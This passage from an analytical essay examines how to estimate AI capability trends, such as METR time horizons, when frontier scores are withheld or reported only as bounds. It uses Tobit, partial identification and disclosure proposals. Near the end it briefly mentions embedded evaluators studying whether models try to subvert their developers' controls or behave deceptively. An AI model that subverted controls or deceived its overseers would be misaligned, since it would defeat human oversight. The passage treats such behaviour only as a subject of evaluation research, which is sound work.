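| 64 hours | 0.98 |
| 256 hours | 0.99997 |

The bound is strong evidence against a trend that predicts 4 hours and moderate evidence against one that predicts 8, but it barely distinguishes between faster trends. The report is only 1.16 times as probable under a prediction of 64 hours as under 32, so it would take about 20 independent bounds of this kind to favour 64 hours over 32 by 20 to 1. It would take about 130 to favour 256 hours over 64 by the same margin.

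An exact result would be far more useful than a bound. If METR had measured exactly 16 hours with the same error, it would be 7 times as probable under a prediction of 16 hours as under 64, and about 3,000 times as probable as under 256. METR's intervals near its limit are slightly narrower than this example assumes, but they leave out differences between models. If those differences raised the total error to two doublings, a trend that predicted 8 hours would still give a 0.31 probability of at least 16, so the bound would be weaker evidence against slow trends as well.

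An analyst also cannot measure a new pace from a run of bounds. Suppose the exact results end when the trend reaches 16 hours, and three models released 4, 8 and 12 months afterwards are all reported as "at least 16 hours". The analyst allows the trend to change speed at the last exact result. The table gives the probability that all three models would be reported this way, for different speeds after that point.

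| Doublings a year after the last exact result | Predicted horizon after one year | Probability of all three bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 45 hours | 0.54 |
| 3 | 128 hours | 0.82 |
| 6 | 1,024 hours | 0.98 |
| 12 | 65,536 hours | 0.99997 |

The probability keeps rising with the speed, so maximum likelihood has no finite answer. A computer would report either a very large number or whatever value it had reached when the search stopped. The analyst can get a sensible figure by extending the old slope, but this assumes that progress did not accelerate. If the analyst fits a smooth curve instead, its later path depends mainly on how the earlier exact scores bend and on the chosen family of curves. In either case, the estimated speed beyond the last exact score comes from the assumed line or curve, not from the hidden results.

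A bound can reveal acceleration only when the old trend predicts a value well below the limit at the new date. If the trend predicted 4 hours and a model then achieved at least 16, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference. METR's series was much closer to the limit. Starting from its estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a trend that doubles every four months reaches 16 hours in less than two months, so the bound for Mythos Preview is roughly what the old pace would have produced, though it is equally compatible with a much faster pace.

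## What can be concluded without assuming why results are missing

When a bound is consistent with several trends, an analyst can report every trend that the public record allows, rather than choosing one by assuming a normal curve or guessing at developers' motives. Economists call this partial identification. The analyst first works out the range of trends possible given the data and the least disputed assumptions, then shows how much each further assumption narrows that range.

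### Worst-case bounds

Manski (1988) illustrates the idea in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* with a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 homeless men in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later to see how many had found a home. They located 64, of whom 21 had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had one, the share was 21 out of 106, or 20%. If all of them did, it was 63 out of 106, or 59%. The true share for the 106 men lies between those figures, no matter why the 42 were missing. For women the range was wider, from 10% to 65%, because the interviewers lost track of more than half of them.

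The same reasoning works for test scores. Let m be the average published score, p the share of scores that are hidden, and K₀ and K₁ the lowest and highest values a hidden score could have. Then

m(1 − p) + K₀p ≤ true average ≤ m(1 − p) + K₁p.

The width of the range is p(K₁ − K₀), so it depends only on the share of scores that are hidden and how far they could vary. In *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, Manski (1990) applied this reasoning to comparing treatments, where the missing data are the results people would have had under a treatment they did not receive.

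In the earlier example of twelve models, the average at date 0 was 47.5. At date 2 the published scores were 60 and 65, and if the two hidden scores could be anything from 0 to 100, the average was between 31.25 and 81.25. Average progress was therefore between −8.1 and 16.9 points a period. That range includes the 12.5 and 2.5 points of the earlier scenarios, but it also includes negative values, so the average may have fallen.

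The range for the frontier is more useful, because a hidden score can raise the best score at a date but not lower it. The best score was 55 at date 0 and at least 65 at date 2, so the frontier rose by 5 to 22.5 points per period.

Percentage scores have a minimum and a maximum, but time horizons have no maximum. Manski points out that if a hidden value could be arbitrarily large, so could the average. The share of models above a given horizon still has limits. If ten models come out in a year, four with published horizons above 4 hours and three with no published horizon, then between 40% and 70% of them exceed 4 hours. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, adds that the median also has limits on both sides if more than half of the values are visible. These limits don't help with the frontier, which depends on the single best model.

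### Three models and a hidden time horizon

Manski and Tamer's *Inference on Regressions with Interval Data on a Regressor or Outcome* (2002) extended the approach to values known only to lie within an interval. They assume that the true value is in the interval but make no assumption about where. Tobit, by contrast, assumes a normal distribution, which makes some parts of the interval more likely than others. Manski and Tamer tried their method on incomes from the Current Population Survey, whose top-coding Burkhauser and colleagues studied.

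A small example shows what this means for time horizons. The best models of years 0 and 1 have horizons of 1 hour and 4 hours, and the exact horizon of the best model of year 2 is hidden. Counted in doublings from one hour, the three results are 0, 2 and an unknown number y. The least-squares slope is

b = (y − 0)/2,

since with three evenly spaced dates the middle result has no effect on the slope.

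If the developer reports a horizon of at least 16 hours, y is at least 4 and the slope is at least 2 doublings a year, with no upper limit. If outside evidence also shows that the horizon cannot exceed 64 hours, the slope is between 2 and 3. If the developer reports nothing, the analyst might still assume that the frontier does not fall, so that the third model is at least as good as the second.

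| Information or assumption about the third model | Horizon | Doublings a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Any | Any |
| Frontier does not fall | 4 hours or more | 1 or more | 12 months or less |
| Frontier does not fall, cap of 64 hours | 4 to 64 hours | 1 to 3 | 12 to 4 months |
| Reported as at least 16 hours | 16 hours or more | 2 or more | 6 months or less |
| Reported as at least 16 hours, cap of 64 hours | 16 to 64 hours | 2 to 3 | 6 to 4 months |
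| Reported as at least 16 hours, Tobit with a standard deviation of one doubling | 42 hours (filled in) | 2.7 | 4.5 months |

With the cap in place, the developer's report halves the width of the range, from 2 doublings a year to 1. Tobit reduces the range to a single figure, but only by assuming a particular normal curve. Assuming a standard deviation of half a doubling would change the estimate from 2.7 doublings a year to 2.3. Three results are too few to show which standard deviation is right.

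The ranges in the table describe the slope of the best-fitting line, so they do not require the true trend to be straight.

For longer records, Molinari gives a rule for bounding the slope. To find the lowest possible slope, the analyst puts every hidden result after the average date at the bottom of its interval and every earlier one at the top. Reversing this gives the highest. The range of possible slopes therefore depends on which models have hidden results. If the year 2 horizon were exactly 16 hours and the year 0 horizon were "at least 1 hour", the slope would be at most 2 and would have no lower limit. If both horizons were known only as lower bounds, the slope could be anything.

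Manski and Tamer's method also covers uncertain dates, such as that of a model its developer used internally for weeks before announcing it, but this requires two more assumptions. Average capability must not fall over time, and among models with the same true date, capability must be unrelated to how vague the reported date is. Average capability at a given date is then at least the average for models that are certainly older and at most the average for models that are certainly newer. The second assumption would fail if developers were vaguer about the dates of their strongest models.

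Combining several tests of one model can narrow its range further. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives an example with three doctors whose patients' survival rates lie between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. Similarly, if one test put a model's horizon between 16 and 64 hours and another put it between 8 and 32, the horizon would have to be between 16 and 32 hours, provided that both tests measured the same thing. If the two ranges did not overlap, the tests could not have measured the same thing.

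### Has progress kept its pace, and has it doubled?

In the three-model example, the horizon doubled twice between years 0 and 1. A third result of at least 16 hours means at least two more doublings, so progress has not slowed. The analyst can conclude this without knowing why the exact result is missing.

For the pace of progress to have doubled, the horizon would have needed to double four times in the second year, reaching 64 hours. A report of at least 16 hours leaves that possible but unproven. The analyst could confirm it from a report of at least 64 hours or rule it out from a cap of 32 hours. If the developer reported nothing, the analyst could not answer either question, because the horizon might still be 4 hours.

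A result of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is compatible with two outside estimates that are far apart. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, used the relation between general capability scores and METR's time horizons to predict a horizon of 16 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated 87 hours. These estimates are 0.4 and 2.9 doublings above Opus 4.6, respectively.

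METR's confidence interval for the model is more informative than the bound because it also has an upper end, 55 hours. This is evidence against the estimate of 87 hours, but it isn't decisive, since METR calls measurements in this range unstable. The Decoder reports that METR also said its tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones. So an evaluator that publishes its interval along with the bound gives outsiders some evidence against very fast trends.

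Seeing the hidden evidence may not resolve the uncertainty either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw the evidence that Anthropic later redacted, but much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain. Publishing that evidence would let outsiders check METR's reasoning, but they might still only be able to estimate a range.

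### A range is not a confidence interval

The range in partial identification comes from missing information, so more data with the same gaps do not shrink it. A confidence interval does shrink as the sample grows, because it reflects sampling error.

Both kinds of uncertainty affect the survey of homeless men. The range of 20% to 59% describes the 106 men in the sample. For all homeless men in the city, a 95% confidence interval around the whole range runs from about 12% to 69%. If the sample were a hundred times as large, with the same proportions, the interval would run from 19% to 60%. Even larger samples would not make it narrower than 20% to 59% unless the interviewers found a larger share of the men.

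Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, showed that a slightly narrower interval is enough to cover just the true value, rather than the whole range. When the range is wide, the true value can be close to only one end, so the analyst needs to guard against error on only one side at a time. For the 106 men, this interval runs from about 13% to 67%.

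The ranges for the three-model example also leave out measurement error. If the first model's horizon could be from half an hour to two hours, the range of 2 to 3 doublings a year widens to between 1.5 and 3.5. An analyst should report how much of the width comes from noisy measurements and how much from the hidden result, because repeating the published tests would reduce only the noise.

### How wrong Tobit would have to be

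In sensitivity analysis, as Molinari describes it, the analyst starts with a full model that gives a single answer, then relaxes the most doubtful assumptions and reports how the answer changes.

In the three-model example, Tobit fills in a horizon of 42 hours. That implies 3.4 doublings in the second year, or 1.7 times the earlier pace, so an analyst might conclude that the pace of progress increased but did not double. The conclusion that it did not double is fragile. It is wrong if the true horizon is 64 hours or more, and 64 hours is only 1.5 times the Tobit figure, while METR's usual margin of error is about a factor of 2 in each direction. The claim that progress did not slow down is much safer, because it is wrong only if the horizon is below 16 hours, which the report rules out.

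With many hidden results, the analyst can vary them all together. In the running example for the Tobit model, true progress was 1 unit a year, and entering every hidden score at the cut-off gave a slope of 0.50. Let k be how far the hidden scores really lie above the cut-off, as a multiple of the distance that Tobit predicts. The slope is then

b = 0.50 + 0.50k.

| Hidden scores' distance above the cut-off | Slope |
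|---|---|
| Zero | 0.50 |
| Half of what Tobit predicts | 0.75 |
| As Tobit predicts | 1.00 |
| Twice what Tobit predicts | 1.50 |
| Three times what Tobit predicts | 2.00 |

A claim that progress exceeds 0.75 units a year therefore holds unless Tobit's estimate of the distance is at least twice the true value. Readers who doubt the assumption of a normal curve can judge whether an error that large is plausible. But using the same k for every year is also an assumption. If Tobit were right for every year except the last, and that year's hidden scores were twice as far above the cut-off as it predicts, the slope would be 1.4.

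### Priors on the withholding rule

A Bayesian analyst goes further and assigns each possible explanation a probability, called the prior, before looking at the scores. The analyst then updates these probabilities according to how well each explanation predicts the data.

For the twelve models, estimated progress is 12.5 points a period if developers hide strong results and 2.5 points if they hide weak ones. An analyst who considers the two explanations equally likely expects progress of 7.5 points a period, while one who gives the first a probability of 80% expects 10.5.

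The published scores are the same under both explanations, so the analyst who began at 80% remains at 80%, even after thousands more models with the same pattern of gaps. Analysts who start from different priors therefore do not come to agree, even though they normally would with enough data. Learning the hidden scores of a few models, or reading a company's publication policy, could change the probabilities.

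The prior matters just as much for a single bound. The third model's horizon is at least 16 hours. One analyst might assume it lies between 16 and 64 hours, with every number of doublings in that range equally likely, and another might extend the range to 256 hours. The first prior implies almost no chance that progress at least doubled its pace, while the second implies a 50% chance. Nothing in the public record favours either prior.

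A prior produces a single probability, which many decisions require. However, that probability can look like a finding from the data when it mostly reflects an opinion about developers. Reporting the results under several priors, next to the range that needs no prior, would show how much the probability depends on that opinion.

### Whether the ranges are too wide to use

The usual objection to such ranges is that they are too wide to guide decisions. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, later judged the resulting figures too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes a similar complaint about worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect, which often include zero and so leave open whether the treatment helps or harms. The range for the twelve models, −8.1 to 16.9 points a period, also includes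 zero, so it leaves open whether the trend is upward or downward.

Mild assumptions do not always narrow the range of possible values. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, studied how to estimate the share of cases in a category when language models classify them with errors. When they assumed only that the models' answers tend to be higher for cases in the category, the share could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The range narrowed when they used outside information about how accurate the answers were.

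Manski replies that narrowing the range requires stronger assumptions, which make the conclusion less credible. He calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He made a related point in 1988 about the normal selection model, which he said "trades one set of assumptions for another". A wide range shows how little can be concluded from the data alone, and people who disagree about developers' motives can still agree on that range. Manski suspects that researchers often prefer exact answers because their profession and the public reward such answers.

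This is a good reason to report the range, but it does not make a wide range useful. Manski's answer to that problem comes from decision theory. Imagine a company that must decide whether to replace its security systems now, for $6 million, or wait. The pace of progress is either 2 or 3 doublings a year. Waiting costs nothing at the slower pace but $10 million at the faster one. The company could choose in several ways:

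- **Expected value.** If the company can put a credible probability on the faster pace, it should replace the systems when that probability is above 60%.
- **Maximin.** The company compares the worst outcomes, a loss of $6 million from replacing and $10 million from waiting, and replaces the systems.
- **Minimax regret.** The company compares each choice with the one it would have made had it known the pace. Replacing the systems could turn out to be $6 million worse than waiting, while waiting could turn out to be at most $4 million worse than replacing them. It therefore waits.

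Maximin and minimax regret require only the ends of the range, but they lead to opposite choices here. Manski accepts that when no option is best in every case, a decision maker can call a choice reasonable but not optimal. Both rules also depend on a credible upper limit. If a frontier result is known only to be "at least 16 hours", the possible pace has no maximum, and if the harm from waiting rises with the pace, the worst case has no maximum either. An upper limit on the hidden result may therefore be more useful for a decision than another exact score from an older model.

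## Other evidence that can replace missing scores

When the newest results are known only as bounds, no reanalysis of the published record can show whether AI progress has sped up. An analyst then needs new evidence, which could come from harder tests, how models solve easy tests, their scores on other benchmarks, or evaluators with access to nonpublic information. Each source addresses problems with some of the Tobit model's assumptions but not others.

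### Harder tests

Harder tests can supply the recent exact scores that a frontier trend usually lacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale, using a version of the method behind Epoch's general index. Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Some people had doubted in spring 2026 that Mythos Preview was much of an advance, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of these benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks in those first comparisons were close to saturated, and the gap appeared on newer tests that were further from saturation.

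Some of the disagreement arose because several evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, and not the stronger version that partners received in April. The size of the April version's lead is also uncertain, since the two intervals overlap.

A harder test still has a ceiling that someone has to estimate. On CyberGym, Epoch AI counts 95% as full marks because about 5% of the tasks have descriptions that are too vague. It suspects that the real ceiling is lower and that the benchmark is essentially saturated. An analyst should probably treat Mythos Preview's 83% on that test as a lower bound rather than an exact score. ExploitGym's designers estimated that only 60% to 70% of its tasks were solvable. Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65% and found that any ceiling from 50% up gave similar results.

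Epoch AI's index also had to leave out a result that a censored regression could use. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview completed one simulated network exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, while no other model completed it. The index requires the average share of steps completed, which the institute did not publish. With three complete runs out of ten, the average must be at least 30%, and Tobit can use that lower bound.

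For some abilities, no harder test exists. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark of how well models discover flaws in source code, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 organizations had recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic's partner programme included up to $100 million of free model use, so more searching, rather than better models, could explain much of the rise. A count of real-world results is a poor substitute for a score unless the analyst also knows how much effort produced those results.

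### What a solved task can still reveal

A model that solves every task still leaves transcripts, which record its reasoning, its messages and its use of tools. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether these transcripts can replace the missing score. The researchers recreated saturation from past results:

1. They took the models of one half-year as references and those of the next half-year as targets.
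2. They called a question easy if the three best reference models all answered it correctly, and hard otherwise.
3. They measured each target's capability on the hard questions.
4. They tried to estimate that capability from the target's correct answers to easy questions alone, using the reference models' transcripts and known capabilities as a guide.

In the best method, a language model compared transcripts two at a time for signs of greater capability, and the researchers converted its judgments into a capability estimate. The table gives the average squared error for 16 target models, alongside the error of a baseline that assigns every target the reference models' average capability.

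| Domain | Baseline | Comparing transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Overall, the squared error fell by a factor of 5.3, and the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5 units of capability. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. Three other methods, which scored transcripts one at a time or used features such as their length, did not clearly beat the baseline overall.

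The baseline is weak, though, because it assumes that new models are no better on average than those of the previous half-year. A trend line already predicts some improvement, so the comparison does not show how much transcripts would add to a Tobit estimate.

Transcript estimates could still address an important weakness of Tobit, which relies on the normal curve to infer how far above the ceiling a saturated model lies. A transcript estimate uses evidence about that particular model instead. The judge's error also did not grow with the distance between the target and the best reference model, so the method may work at the frontier.

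Estimating capability from transcripts failed badly once, in mathematics, for the first reasoning models in early 2025. The average squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for other models from the same period. The judge placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, and removing their reasoning from the transcripts only halved the error. An analyst relying on transcripts then would have missed much of a real jump, just as corrections based on public income data missed much of the jump in 1993.

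Developers of closed models usually hide the models' reasoning, which is another obstacle. Without the reasoning, the squared error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity. The judge still beat the baseline for all six closed models tested in coding, including Claude Fable 5. Anyone with access to a public model can produce the transcripts by rerunning an old test, but the developer of an unreleased model would have to share them.

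### Predicting a score from other results

Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so an analyst can also estimate a missing score from a model's other scores. Epoch AI's index does this implicitly when it fits many benchmarks jointly. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) does it directly, using a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in which only 23.3% of the cells have a score. It converts percentages to log-odds and estimates each score from the model's general level, the benchmark's general level, and two further factors for particular strengths.

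When known scores were hidden and then predicted, the median error was 4.6 percentage points. Scores for 27 newer models were also predicted from a table that contained only earlier releases. With five known scores from each new model, the median error for a typical model was 4.8 points.

That is accurate enough for many purposes, but not for measuring capability near a ceiling. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an error of 4.8 points in either direction from a prediction of 50% shifts the capability estimate by about 0.2 units. At a prediction of 95%, the same error means capability could be anywhere from 2.2 to 6.2 units above the benchmark's difficulty.

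The researchers could check predictions only against published scores. If developers tend to withhold scores that are unusually high for a model's general level, a method that learns from the published scores would predict the withheld ones too low, and checking against published scores would not reveal the error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that the gaps in their table are not random, since popular models and popular benchmarks have more entries.

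Tests of a related shortcut give a clearer warning about frontier models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of predicting a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 50 of the questions, using 19 benchmarks that each had full results for at least 84 models. One experiment tested the methods on a random quarter of the models. The other trained them on the weakest half and tested them on the best 30%.

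| Method | Average error, similar models | Average error, better models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 50 random questions | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Plain average with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The method that did best on models similar to those it learned from had nearly three times the error of a plain average when the new models were better. More data barely helped, and with 200 questions its error was still 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. The regressions learn from older models how answers to the chosen questions relate to the total score, and that relation changes when a new model is unlike the older ones.

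The corrected average, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), avoids this problem. It predicts the new model's result on every question from the older models' results, but uses those predictions only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

estimate = m + ((N − n)/N)(r − s).

Here m is the model's real average on the n questions it answered, N is the number of questions in the benchmark, s is the average prediction for the answered questions and r is the average prediction for the rest. Suppose a model answers 50 of 1,000 questions and scores 80%, and that s is 78% and r is 74%. The answered questions were apparently a little easier than the rest, so the estimate is 80 − 0.95 × 4 = 76.2%. If the predictions are equally wrong for both groups of questions, the error cancels out. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) repeated the comparison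 on seven datasets. AIPW again did best on stronger models, and a plain random sample beat all the other methods.

The second experiment is the relevant one for a frontier trend, because a frontier model is better than every earlier release and there are no equally strong models to learn from. Zeng and Papailiopoulos got more encouraging results partly because their method had recent models to learn from. It did worse on the newest third of models when it learned only from the oldest third instead of the middle third.

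Both plain averages and AIPW need the new model's real answers to randomly chosen questions. An evaluator can collect these answers for a public model, but neither method works if the developer publishes nothing or picks which results to publish. Prediction therefore fills gaps left when nobody ran a test, mostly among models not at the frontier.

### Evaluators who can see the hidden results

Tobit assumes that whether a score is withheld depends only on a known cut-off, which is its hardest assumption to satisfy. An independent evaluator could make this assumption unnecessary by deciding in advance which models to test and publishing every result. CAISI could do this if the government let it publish.

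METR came close to such a design in an exercise that covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models at the time. The exercise therefore selected models by date and capability rank, as a frontier series should. If evaluators ran the same tests at fixed intervals, the results would also have clear dates. But the companies took part voluntarily, and METR was assessing the risk of misaligned AI agents, not building a record of capability scores.

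An external test may take place well after a company first had the capability being measured. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, the company might have had much of the same capability for months. Apollo Research argues for giving evaluators the same access as employees.

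Anthropic announced such an arrangement on 15 October 2026, giving METR staff employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six employees received it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the assessments. The company says it cannot share everything itself because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

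A company that can veto reports can hide the existence of a result, so readers who see only the published reports can't tell how many others there were. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic did neither.

Wider access did not lead to fuller publication. In the redacted November study of AI research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Evaluators with wider access also see more information that the company wants to keep private. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that redactions had occurred, and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

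Those conclusions are informative about risk but hard to use in a regression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it "plausible" that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold. A regression could use that threshold as a bound only if the review had concluded that the models had crossed it.

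OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They work within agreed scopes and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

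The bigger limitation for a capability trend is that these assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they may produce no capability scores even if nobody redacts anything. Still, OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which could help readers tell whether a missing result was removed or the test was never run.

A delay can bias the trend if it depends on the results. If OpenAI held back every result for six months, the past trend would be unbiased, because whether a result was missing would depend only on its date. But at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the public would be about 7 points behind. If OpenAI asked for delays only when results were alarming, the published record would understate recent capabilities until the missing reports came out.

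Evaluators could also verify a company's statements about its hidden models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test developers' safety claims and report the outcome publicly. They could test a claim such as "none of our internal models has a time horizon above 64 hours" in the same way. If verified, the claim would supply the upper limit that a bound of "at least 16 hours" lacks.

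### Reporting what is withheld

Without publishing any exact score, a developer could correct several premises by stating a few facts about each withheld result, as in this invented record.

| Fact | Example | What it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of withheld results | Three models tested, no scores published | Turns a truncated sample into one with a known number of gaps |
| Test dates | February, May and August | Places each gap on the time axis |
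| Rule | Since January, no exact result above 16 hours | Shows whether withholding depends on a fixed cut-off |
| Range | One model at 16 to 64 hours, two at 64 to 256 | Limits each hidden value on both sides |
| Test version and set-up | Same tasks and tools as for the published models | Makes hidden and exact results comparable |

Existing reporting proposals cover little of this. STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Its criteria cover matters such as the number of test questions, the uncertainty of the scores and human performance on the same test, but not how many results a developer left out. Reed and colleagues used STREAM to compare three developers' reports and found seven criteria that none of the reports met, including giving an example question and stating what evidence would prove a conclusion wrong.

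Under STREAM, a developer can omit a sensitive detail and still meet the criterion if a third party attests to it. An embedded evaluator could attest to the number, dates and ranges of withheld scores in the same way, so that readers would not have to trust the developer's own count. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* sets a modest precedent by noting that the version METR saw contained five passages missing from the public one.

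*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that gathers published results into a common format, and uses it to examine more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so a withheld result will rarely turn up elsewhere. The system flags missing details in published results, but it has no entries for unpublished ones. Its only field for voluntary disclosure records whether a model or benchmark is still in use. A second field could record that a withheld result exists and give its range.

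Common reasons for secrecy mostly do not apply to such a field. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network, a group of government bodies that evaluate AI, lists what evaluators should keep private: dangerous test questions, methods for defeating safeguards, and test sets that could leak into training data. All of these concern the contents of a test. The network also suggests sharing more with trusted parties than with the public.

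Economists who checked top-coded incomes against the Census Bureau's internal data followed a stricter version of that idea, because they could publish only results the Bureau had cleared. An evaluator inside an AI company could similarly fit the trend to every score, including the hidden ones, and publish only the slope, its margin of error and the number of models. Unlike the Census Bureau, which gains nothing from a particular finding about inequality, an AI company may care a great deal about how fast its progress looks. Someone outside the company should therefore choose the calculation, preferably before seeing the scores.

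Limited disclosure makes the estimated trend much more precise. In the running example for the Tobit model, knowing the number, dates and cut-off of the hidden results gave four fifths of the reduction in the slope's standard error that publishing every score would have given.

A range is even more informative than a one-sided bound. Suppose developers reported time horizons only in fixed bands, such as 4 to 16 hours, 16 to 64 and 64 to 256, and the errors had a standard deviation of one doubling. The standard error of the slope would be only about 15% larger than with exact results, the same loss of precision as removing a quarter of the models at random. Developers would have to fix the bands in advance and use them for every model, so that the boundaries could not depend on the score.

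Publishing even a band has drawbacks for the company, because competitors learn what is achievable and a high result on a test of dangerous abilities could attract thieves. Revealing that an unreleased model exists may be more sensitive than revealing its range, because competitors can infer from the date alone how quickly the company is working. These are reasons to use wider bands or a fixed delay, or to publish one cleared slope for several companies together. They are weaker reasons to hide the number of withheld results entirely, since competitors learn very little from a count for the past year, and without it outsiders cannot tell how much of the record is missing.
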